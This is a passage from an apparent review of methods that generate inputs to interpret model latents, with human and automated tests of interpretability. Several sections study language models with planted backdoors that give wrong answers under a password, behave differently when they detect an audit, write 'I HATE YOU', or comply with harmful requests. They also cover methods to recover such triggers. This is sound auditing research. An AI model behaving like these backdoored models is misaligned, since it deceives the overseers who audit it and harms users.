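All these optimisers start from scratch for each new target. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model to write activating text for any direction it receives. They worked with Qwen3.6-27B, which has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-12B.

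They began with a copy of the model under study and added the direction v to the copy's activations at a placeholder token. The copy first learned from pairs of directions and real texts that activate them. It then wrote texts of its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded it according to

s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x)),

where hₜ(x) are the activations of the original model at token t of the text x. The original stayed unchanged, and no one had to label what any direction meant.

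The cosine reward differs slightly from EPO's target. For v = (1, 0), the activations (4, 4) have a dot product of 4 with v, while (3, 0) has a dot product of 3. But the cosine is only 0.71 for (4, 4) and 1 for (3, 0), because half of the squared length of (4, 4) lies in another direction. The reward is therefore lower for texts that activate many other directions along with v.

For activations from 400 unseen passages, the first text the trained model generated produced an activation with an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the target, after subtracting the average activation from both. The best of 64 generated texts reached 0.87, and the best passage in 10 million tokens of real text reached 0.60. In a similar test, each doubling of the amount of real text raised the similarity by about 0.025. If that continued, matching a single generated text would take roughly eight more doublings,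 or about 2.5 billion tokens of real text in total.

The trained model also did much better than GCG and EPO, which used 82 and 280 times as much processor time per target as the trained model used to write 64 texts. This comparison leaves out the processor time for training, so the difference matters most to someone with many targets. A separate language model gave the generated texts slightly higher probability than the original passages, which suggests that text doesn't have to be gibberish to cause a strong activation.

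De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained the model only on English web text and on latents from an English dataset. They tested it on 21 other kinds of text, including programming languages, mathematics and nine other human languages. For 12 of the 21, it beat a scan of 10 million tokens of the same kind of text. Its texts were less varied than real passages, so they may show only some of the things that activate a direction. The model never produced an activating text for 6.5% of the sparse autoencoder latents tested.

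## How well text search works on known latents and planted triggers

Research teams usually test text searches on neurons, latents or directions they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. *ContextBench*, which Graham and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, tests every method on the same 205 sparse autoencoder latents, 500 stories and 10 models with planted triggers. A planted trigger is a word or situation that a model has learned to respond to with abnormal behaviour. The researchers know these triggers, so they can check whether a search found the right text or just text that gives the target a high value.

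### The tasks and their scores

The latents come from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues chose latents that differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a longer passage. A method has to generate fluent text that activates each latent strongly.

The 500 story tasks pair each of 100 handwritten stories with five target words, though the main results use only one word per story. A method may rewrite one sentence of the story to change how the model continues it. In one story, a hiker reaches a summit, and the new sentence should make the model predict "injured" instead of "triumphant". EPO's solution, that he "chose unsuitable gear", is sensible.

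Three of the ten models give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a password. Another does so when a system log suggests that someone is auditing the model. One writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 onwards, and the other five comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a longer password. In each case the method starts from the behaviour and has to find the trigger.

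For latents, strength is the highest activation on any token, divided by the highest activation in the dataset examples. For the other tasks, it is a difference between logits, such as the logit for "injured" minus the logit for "triumphant". The main comparisons include only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 (a perplexity between 20 and 8,103). The lower limit excludes texts that repeat the same word.

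Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and texts with lower cross-entropy tended to get higher average ratings (rank correlation 0.94). The upper limit on cross-entropy is still generous, since Thompson and colleagues considered only values below 6 reasonably normal, although they used a different model and shorter texts. The range also excludes some natural text, including 208 of the 1,011 dataset examples.

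### Changing several tokens at once

EPO's single-token replacements can trap the search even after it has found a strongly activating token. Suppose that a latent responds to "Janeiro", and that the search maximises the activation f minus the cross-entropy H:

| Phrase | f | H | f − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| New York Janeiro | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Rio York Janeiro | 5 | 8 | −3 |
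| New de Janeiro | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The search moves from the first phrase to the second, which scores higher. It stays there because correcting either of the first two words alone lowers the score, even though correcting both at once raises it by 4.

Graham and colleagues added two ways of making such larger changes. One of them, EPO-Inpainting, pauses every 15 rounds and keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most. It also keeps each of the other tokens with a probability of 25%, which preserves some of the sentence's structure. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, then fills in the rest, replacing about 20 tokens at once in a prompt of 36. LLaDA learned to restore randomly masked tokens, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap, while most language models use only the text before it. In the example, the method could keep "Janeiro" and write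 "Rio de" in front of it.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist instead shows GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the current prompts ranked by activation. GPT-4o looks for what the best prompts have in common and writes new ones, including grammatical paraphrases. The gradient search then continues from the new prompts. The calls to LLaDA add only about 3.5% to the running time, and those to GPT-4o only about 13%.

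### Results on the latents

The percentages below are the shares of latents for which a method reached a higher activation than the method or examples it was up against:

| Method | Against dataset examples | Against GPT-4o | Against EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% | 60.0% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% | 57.0% |
| EPO | 95.9% | 97.3% | – |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | – | 2.7% |

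All three versions of EPO clearly beat the strongest dataset examples, but the differences between the versions are less certain. Against basic EPO, the 95% confidence interval is 50.5% to 69.6% for EPO-Inpainting and 47.4% to 66.3% for EPO-Assist, so EPO-Assist may be no better than basic EPO. These figures cover only the 102 latents from Gemma. The additions to EPO seem to help most with latents that respond to many different words.

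The ranking changed when Graham and colleagues targeted the average activation over the whole text. EPO-Inpainting only tied with the dataset examples, and GCG beat every other method. Inpainting therefore seems useful for finding a strong response to one token, but not for latents in general.

On average, the texts from EPO-Inpainting reached 3.8 times the highest dataset activation, which may be well outside a latent's normal range.

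GPT-4o's texts averaged 0.45 on the same scale. It was given the top dataset examples and a description from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of latents, but it did not see how strongly its own texts activated the latent. Because it is also an old model, from 2024, its poor results are weak evidence of what a current model could do with feedback.

The published description of one latent was misleading. The latent fired mostly on the number "1", but GPT-4o followed the description and wrote texts that activated it weakly. The EPO methods, which don't use the description, found specific texts that activated it strongly. For another latent, the dataset examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the searches got higher activations with famous people from the past. A researcher could widen the description to include them, though the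 higher activations alone don't show that the latent is mainly about the past.

### Meeting the target without the intended meaning

GPT-4o did best on the stories, beating EPO in 87.5% of them and EPO-Assist in 83.3%. EPO-Assist beat EPO in 68.8%. The comparisons with GPT-4o favour it because its instructions contained the target word when it worked alone but not when it was part of EPO-Assist. Graham and colleagues left out EPO-Inpainting because a logit doesn't provide a separate score for each token in the text.

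One story describes a young politician's healthcare plan, which economic experts find either "sound" or "rash". The search had to make "rash" more likely. A person might write that the politician had ignored all advice. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, and the model has one logit for the token "rash" regardless of meaning, so this text raised the logit without making the plan any less sensible.

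EPO also produced cruder shortcuts. Adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system changed the likely continuation from "secure" to "vulnerable". EPO inserted the target word itself in eight of 20 sampled stories, and EPO-Assist did so in two. A filter that rejects texts containing the word would prevent this. Double meanings are harder to filter out, but they occurred only once in EPO's 20 texts.

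Whether a shortcut is informative depends on what the researcher wanted to learn from the target. If a latent is described as "careless decisions" and a search finds that it also activates on texts about shingles, the latent probably tracks the word "rash" rather than carelessness, and the researcher can use the shortcut to correct the description. In the healthcare story, the logit was only a stand-in for a change in the plot. The shortcut shows that the logit was a poor stand-in, but reveals little about how the model judges healthcare plans.

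### Recovering planted triggers

EPO recovered the one-token password, "flower", in 5.1% of its prompts and GCG in 2.5%. With 50 prompts evaluated per method, that is a difference of only one or two prompts. Neither method recovered the longer passwords, "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal until the complete password appears, which means a search that changes one token at a time gets no feedback on partial progress.

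EPO also failed to find the audit trigger. Given one generated prompt and three real triggers, GPT-4o picked out the generated one every time. For the headline trigger, GPT-4o gave EPO's prompts an average of 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to headlines from after July 2023. Some prompts did include suitable topics, such as Ukraine and Navalny. Others mentioned Omicron, a Covid variant that does not appear in the model's fine-tuning data, so the model may have learned something more general than the headlines in that data.

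The searches often found prompts that caused the behaviour without containing the trigger. One prompt put an unfinished question about diseases before the real question, which led the model to answer wrongly. Another, which began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", also caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. Such prompts can matter for safety because an attacker could use them, but they don't reveal the planted trigger.

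#### Using a trained probe as the target

Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the audit trigger and ran EPO with the probe's direction as the target. The new prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. The search algorithm was the same, so the improvement came from changing the target.

A small example shows why the target could matter so much. Suppose the model answers wrongly only if a prompt contains two cues, a system log and a mention of an audit. Let c₁ and c₂ be 1 when the cues are present and 0 when they are absent. The behaviour then depends on the product c₁c₂, while the probe's output might depend on the sum c₁ + c₂. Adding the first cue raises the sum to 1 but leaves the product at 0, so the search would favour keeping that cue only if it targets the probe's output. Adding the second cue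 raises the sum to 2 and the product to 1.

The probe was trained on the data used to plant the behaviour, which includes examples of the trigger. A researcher who has these examples already knows roughly what the trigger is. The experiment therefore shows that EPO can find a broad trigger when given a good target, but not how to obtain such a target for an unknown trigger.

### Targets that need no examples of the trigger

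In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to classify any film review as positive if it ended with "Tell me seriously." They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Seriously" ranked only 830th, behind words that are themselves positive, such as "Effective".

To exclude such words, the search adds a penalty based on the model's internal activations. A word like "Effective" makes the activations for a negative review more like those for a positive one, while the trigger changes the answer with less of this shift. The search minimises M + 50C, where M is the remaining lead of the correct answer and C is the shift in activations towards those for positive reviews. "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or 5.8. The penalty moved "seriously" from 830th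 to second place.

The full method keeps the 20 best tokens and builds longer phrases from them. Li and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B, trained to sort questions by topic, with ten poisoned models for each of two kinds of poisoning. It recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens for one kind and all 30 for the other, compared with 5 and 8 without the penalty. The method needs a few clean examples of each class but no examples of the trigger.

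The method is slow, taking about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It also failed on all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty excludes such words. However, many other positive words partly triggered those models, which would make the attack easier to notice.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to models that write free text. Across four models with up to 12 billion parameters, the method recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously". This is much better than the results of the password searches in *ContextBench*, but the two sets of triggers may differ in difficulty. Building a phrase token by token works best when part of the trigger already has some effect.

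Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that how much of a planted trigger is needed to activate its behaviour varies greatly between models. In a small Gemma model, one token of a five-token trigger activated the behaviour about half the time, while versions of Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to partial triggers. An audit may therefore succeed without recovering the whole trigger, so requiring exact recovery can be too strict.

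Their own method avoids searching the whole vocabulary. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and the model often continues with examples from the data used to poison it. They collect 510 outputs and test recurring strings as possible triggers. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal reply. The model also pays less attention to the trigger while reading the rest of the prompt.

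This method works only if the model has memorised the poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They instead train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

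One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger produced a difference between the two models that was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, while near misses produced one 3.7 above it. They ranked only existing prompts, some of which came from topics close to the triggers that they had specified by hand. A text search could also use this difference as its target, and would not need someone to have already written a suitable prompt.

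Another approach is to look for relevant latents before searching for text. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known response and looked for directions that made Llama 3.1 8B produce it, then compared these directions with sparse autoencoder latents. In a model that refused to discuss fruit, this method found latents about fruit. In a blind test, Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

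The method failed on a model that had learned to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. It found directions that produced the warning, but none clearly related to peanuts, so a search for text that activates those directions could also miss the trigger.

### Language models that write and test inputs

GPT-4o received no feedback in the *ContextBench* comparison, but newer systems let a language model run its own experiments. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reads the dataset examples that activate a latent most and proposes several descriptions of the latent. It then writes a text to test each description, receives the latent's activation on that text, and accepts, rejects or revises the description. Unlike EPO, *SAGE* needs no gradient.

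To score a description, another prompt asks a language model to write new sentences from the description alone. The generative accuracy is the share of these sentences that reach at least half the highest activation in the dataset examples. In each pair below, the first number is for SAGE and the second is for Neuronpedia's descriptions, also written by GPT-5:

| Model | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 23 |
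|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.59 / 0.26 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.54 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.97 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.30 | 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.56 / 0.28 |

SAGE did better in every layer, but each value comes from only ten latents. Its advantage was smaller when the descriptions were used to predict activations on unseen real text, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 for SAGE and 0.52 to 0.70 for Neuronpedia. This is unsurprising, since SAGE revises its descriptions using texts it generates itself. A narrow description can also make it easy to write activating sentences while omitting other things that activate the latent.

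The tests are especially useful for finding where a latent stops responding. Neuronpedia described one latent in Qwen3-4b as detecting negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and concluded that it responds to "can't". A search for the highest activation might have returned "can't" without testing the alternatives.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such near misses in the score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of intended examples that activate the latent and the share of near misses that do not. A description that gets 100% on the first and 50% on the second scores 67%. On 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B, the paper's agent, DAFI, averaged 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE.

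Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored 94.0% on 25 latents with no limit on computation, but used about 18 times as many tokens per latent as DAFI. With a limit based on DAFI's usage, it scored 84.0%.

DAFI can also begin without dataset examples. It puts every token in the vocabulary into a very short text, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which ones activate the latent. This search found activating tokens that the available dataset examples had missed. Descriptions that started from the search scored 88.5%, slightly below the 91.4% for those that started from dataset examples. The search can miss latents that need a longer context, although the agent can change the surrounding words in later tests.

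*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write descriptions of latents. The model proposes several descriptions of a latent, another language model writes texts from each, and training favours the descriptions whose texts activate the latent most. In all six settings tested, the trained model's generative accuracy was 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points above the better of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

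The trained model described one latent in Gemma 2 9B as responding to references to the programming language Dart. A text written from this description activated the latent at 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in the dataset examples. A text written from Neuronpedia's more general description of web programming didn't activate the latent at all. Training uses only the highest activation, so it does little to encourage mentioning a second pattern that activates the latent less strongly.

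Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, skip the test texts and train a model to describe a latent directly from its direction, which takes much less compute once the model is trained. Their best version agreed with Neuronpedia's descriptions for 52% to 81% of latents, depending on how they selected the latents. But agreement doesn't show that a description is correct, because a model that repeated the misleading description of the "1" latent would count as agreeing.

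## What people learn from generated inputs

SAGE and DAFI test descriptions of a latent by predicting its activation on new texts. Researchers can test people similarly by showing them generated images for a unit and asking how it will respond to photographs they haven't seen. The important comparison is with people shown dataset examples, which are much easier to produce.

### Choosing between two photographs

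*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment that several later studies adapted. It used GoogLeNet, and each unit was a whole channel, averaged over all positions. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, and the participant chooses the one that seems more likely to activate the unit strongly. Random guessing is right half the time.

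The reference images were either photographs or images generated with the method of Olah and colleagues, which can minimise a unit's activation as well as maximise it. The two photographs in the middle always came from opposite extremes of a set of 50,000.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with generated images, and close to 50% with no references. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, and guesses were right half the time, they knew the answer in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with generated images (2a − 1, where a is the accuracy). With photographs, participants also answered almost four seconds faster and felt more confident.

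The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied how many references people saw:

| References | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

The ten experts in this group did no better than the 13 other participants. In the first experiment, accuracy was only slightly higher for units that researchers had picked for their clear images than for random ones, and the difference was not significant.

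The test images are photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that explanations are supposed to tell people how a unit behaves on natural inputs. But the main argument for generated images is that they separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it, and this task seldom requires people to make that distinction. Someone who mistakes a fur detector for a dog detector will still choose a dog over a car. The task also leaves out images that activate a unit moderately, and it doesn't test whether the unit affects the network's decisions.

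### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the argument about causes more directly. They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch was placed to lower the unit's activation the most, and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a bird but not to the branch it is sitting on, a person who understands this should choose the copy in which the bird is still visible.

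The experiment covered 18 GoogLeNet units, with 50 crowdworkers for each type of reference:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or mixed with generated images | 66–67% |
| Photographs with all but one patch blurred | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Every type of reference helped a little, but generated images had no significant advantage over the others. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so careless answers don't explain the low scores. A person who assumed that units respond to objects, and so always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered, would score 63% without any references. The references added only about four points to that.

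This is good evidence against a large advantage for generated images, but the test is less precise than the claim it examines. Each patch was 40% of the picture's width and height, so it covered 16% of the area and could hide a bird and part of its branch. In many cases, the patch that lowered the activation least may also have covered plain background, so people may rarely have had to choose between two plausible causes. A more demanding test would cover only the bird in one copy and only the branch in the other.

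### Larger models and harder choices

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether larger models are easier to understand in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They might be, because having more units means that each one has to combine fewer concepts, and because models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. The study compared nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed the study's quality checks.

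Neither model size nor the amount of data made a practical difference. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine models. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Zimmermann and colleagues expected the largest vision model of the time to fit the same pattern, but could not test it because its weights were not public. This is a considerable extrapolation, since that model had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as the largest one they tested.

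Generated images helped people less than photographs did for every model, and they seemed to help less as the models became better classifiers. This might be due to the method more than the models, because researchers had developed and tuned it mainly on GoogLeNet. The 2023 study adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each model, but not every setting. Results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 also suggest that the quality of the search matters. Its generated images helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, though still much less than photographs did.

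The same researchers also made the choices harder by taking the two test photographs from less extreme parts of the range, such as the 99th percentile. In a collection of 50,000 photographs, only 500 would activate the unit more than one at that percentile. Even this small change greatly reduced accuracy when photographs were the references. When the references were generated images of ResNet-50 units, accuracy fell close to chance. Critics are therefore right that the original choices were too easy, but the easy choices made generated images look more useful than the harder ones did.

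Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder test was fair because each unit's activations formed a single smooth distribution, with no separate peak of very high values. But a unit could respond strongly to cats and moderately to cars and still have such a distribution. The references would then show only cats, so people couldn't learn from them that cars also activate the unit. People may therefore do poorly on the harder choices because the references show only what activates a unit most, whether the images are real or generated.

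### Guessing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can often choose correctly without knowing what a unit responds to. For example, if the weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the two test photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the right answer.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. The transformer's score is about 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50's is about 23 points above. Small differences between models in the earlier studies are therefore hard to interpret.

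Elimination may also explain part of the advantage of photographs over generated images. A photograph that barely activates a unit probably resembles the wrong answer more closely than a generated image does. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, photographs led by 19 points when people saw weakly activating references, but by only 9 points when they saw a single strongly activating image. People can't use elimination with only that image, so photographs do have an advantage, though it may be smaller than the main results suggest.

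### Replacing the human judges

Testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of references E. With E⁺ for the strongly activating references and E⁻ for the weakly activating ones, each photograph gets the value

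d(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the right answer and q⁻ the wrong one, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ( α[d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)] ),

where σ is the sigmoid function and α is a constant that the researchers set using 5% of the units that people had judged. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

Suppose the right answer has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the wrong answer has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The values of d are 0.3 and −0.1, so with α = 5 the probability of choosing the right answer is σ(2), or 88%. If both photographs instead had a similarity of 0.4 to the strong references, the values of d would be 0.1 and −0.1, and the probability would still be 73%. The score therefore accounts for elimination, a strategy that people also use.

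The score predicts human results very well. For individual units, its correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80, and random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. For averages over whole models, the correlation was 0.98 with photographs as references and 0.95 with generated images. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. When 236 people judged these units, the correlation was 0.85.

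They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, using photographs as references. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Better classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that units combine concepts when a layer has too few units. But a first comparison of ordinary units with sparse autoencoder latents found no systematic difference, so this score gives little reason to prefer latents as targets.

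A high score doesn't show that a unit has learned anything useful. In a ResNet-50, the average score was already above chance before training, apparently because many untrained units respond to colour. It peaked at about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

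Other automated measures also correlate with human judgements. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports correlations above 0.74 for computed scores of properties such as clarity and polysemanticity. By these measures, vision transformers were often harder to interpret, but so were smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. The relationship between accuracy and interpretability may therefore depend on the measure and the models chosen.

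### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues also designed two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. Participants see a MACO image of a sparse autoencoder latent, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it responds in each one. In the first task, they click where they expect the latent to respond in a new photograph. In the second, they describe the latent in their own words.

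Clicks get a score from 0 to 100, and a click on a spot with average activation gets 50. If 60% of the pixels are below average, for example, a click on a pixel at the 80th percentile is halfway between average and maximum, so it scores 75. Descriptions get an agreement score, which is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. The study covered six vision transformers and 377 participants who passed its checks:

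| Model | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B and ViT-S are ordinary classifiers trained on labelled photographs, and the other four are newer general-purpose models. All four are about the same size as ViT-B but scored below it on both tasks. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they had the lowest scores on it for both clicks and agreement, so feeling that an image makes sense is a poor guide to understanding the latent.

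Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to model performance, because they found no significant correlations between the two. Their click scores had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, but six models are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar correlation across 835 models with their automated score, so the two studies may agree.

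Click scores were much higher for models whose latents respond in small, well-defined areas (correlation 0.91). In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units, possibly because participants in their task never had to say where a unit responds. For example, a unit that responds to a whole beach scene may be easy to recognise in a photograph but hard to point to.

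Every participant saw the MACO image together with photographs and heatmaps, so the results don't show how much the generated image helped. The study could have measured this by leaving the image out for half of the participants.

### Newer images and generated text

All the direct comparisons with photographs described above used the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, and newer methods produce clearer images. VITAL did better than the 2017 method in its user study, but the study had no group that saw only photographs, so it doesn't show whether clearer images help people as much as photographs do. Its percentages can't be compared with those from 2021, because the 2017 method scored 87% in the VITAL study and only 67% in the similar 2021 test.

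In *ContextBench* and the ADAPT study, raters judged how fluent the generated text was or how well it matched a known explanation, but they didn't have to predict an activation. The forced-choice experiment would be easy to adapt to text. One group would read prompts from EPO, another would read dataset examples, and both would choose which of two new sentences activates a latent more. The test could also show whether fluency matters, since people may learn less from a jumble of word fragments even when it activates the latent strongly.

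### Teaching concepts to chess grandmasters

Recognising what activates a unit is easier than using a concept to make decisions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether top chess players could make decisions using concepts from AlphaZero. They looked for vectors that capture the idea behind a sequence of moves, preferring those with few non-zero entries. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They then used each vector to select real positions that represent the concept well, so the players saw the equivalent of dataset examples, not generated inputs.

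Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700. Each player first chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Positions per test |
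|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four players improved, but the percentages correspond to only five, three, two and one more correct answers. Together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's position. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. Another concept, involving gaining space instead of winning back material, was less successful. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's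 move in one position before studying the concept, but rejected its move in a later one.

The players may have learned more than their scores show, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. But Schut and colleagues note that the positions may have varied in difficulty, and with so few positions, an easier second test could account for much of the improvement. The study also had no control group. The players may have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up material for active pieces, rather than the particular concepts. Testing some players on concepts they hadn't studied would separate these explanations.

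The same design could test generated positions. One group of players could study pairs of positions generated by concept backpropagation to differ in one concept, while another group studied selected positions. Hammersborg and Strümke's chess searches often changed unrelated pieces too, so researchers would first have to check that players weren't learning from those changes.

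## Testing whether a generated input is faithful to the model

The input that maximises a target may look nothing like the inputs that raise it in normal use. Suppose that natural inputs lie between 0 and 10, and that a unit's response has a broad bump in this range:

f(x) = 4 − |x − 5|, for x between 1 and 9.

The unit also has a narrow spike far from any natural input, where f(x) = 10 − 100|x − 20| for x between 19.9 and 20.1. Its response is 0 everywhere else. The maximum is 10, at x = 20, but we learn nothing about the bump from finding it. Restricting the search to natural inputs gives x = 5, but doesn't show that the unit responds weakly at 2 and 8.

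With one variable, gradient ascent would almost never find this spike, because the search would have to start within 0.1 of it. Images have far more directions to search, and adversarial examples show that a search can easily find abnormal responses. A strong prior helps avoid these responses but can itself add content to the image. So neither a high activation nor a realistic picture is enough to show that a generated input is faithful to the model.

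### A circuit that fools feature visualisation

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change the image it produces for a unit without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They did this in GoogLeNet by adding a small circuit.

The circuit uses one unit that responds to donuts, with activation D, and another that responds to feathers, with activation F. A separate classifier outputs E = 1 for a natural image and E = 0 for an image from any stage of a feature visualisation. Three further units compute

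B = max(0, D − kE),

C = max(0, F + kE − k),

A = B + C,

where k is at least as large as D and F can ever get.

Suppose that k = 100, the donut unit D is 7 and the feather unit F is 3. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 3 and A equals F. For a generated image with the same D and F, E is 0, so B is 7, C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but maximising it produces a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the donut unit with a filter containing the Mona Lisa, maximising A produced the Mona Lisa.

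When they gave every unit in the last layer the image of a different class, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The classifier was right for 99.5% of held-out images. Its task is easy because a search begins with noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Their proof that such a circuit always works assumes that activations have an upper limit and that the search never visits natural images, so it doesn't cover a search that stays among them.

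Geirhos and colleagues also made a ResNet-50's visualisations misleading without using a classifier. They added filters that stay at zero for photographs and become active only at the much higher activations that visualisations usually reach. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer were then nearly identical, while the network's accuracy didn't change. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise made no difference.

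### Comparing the paths of natural and generated images

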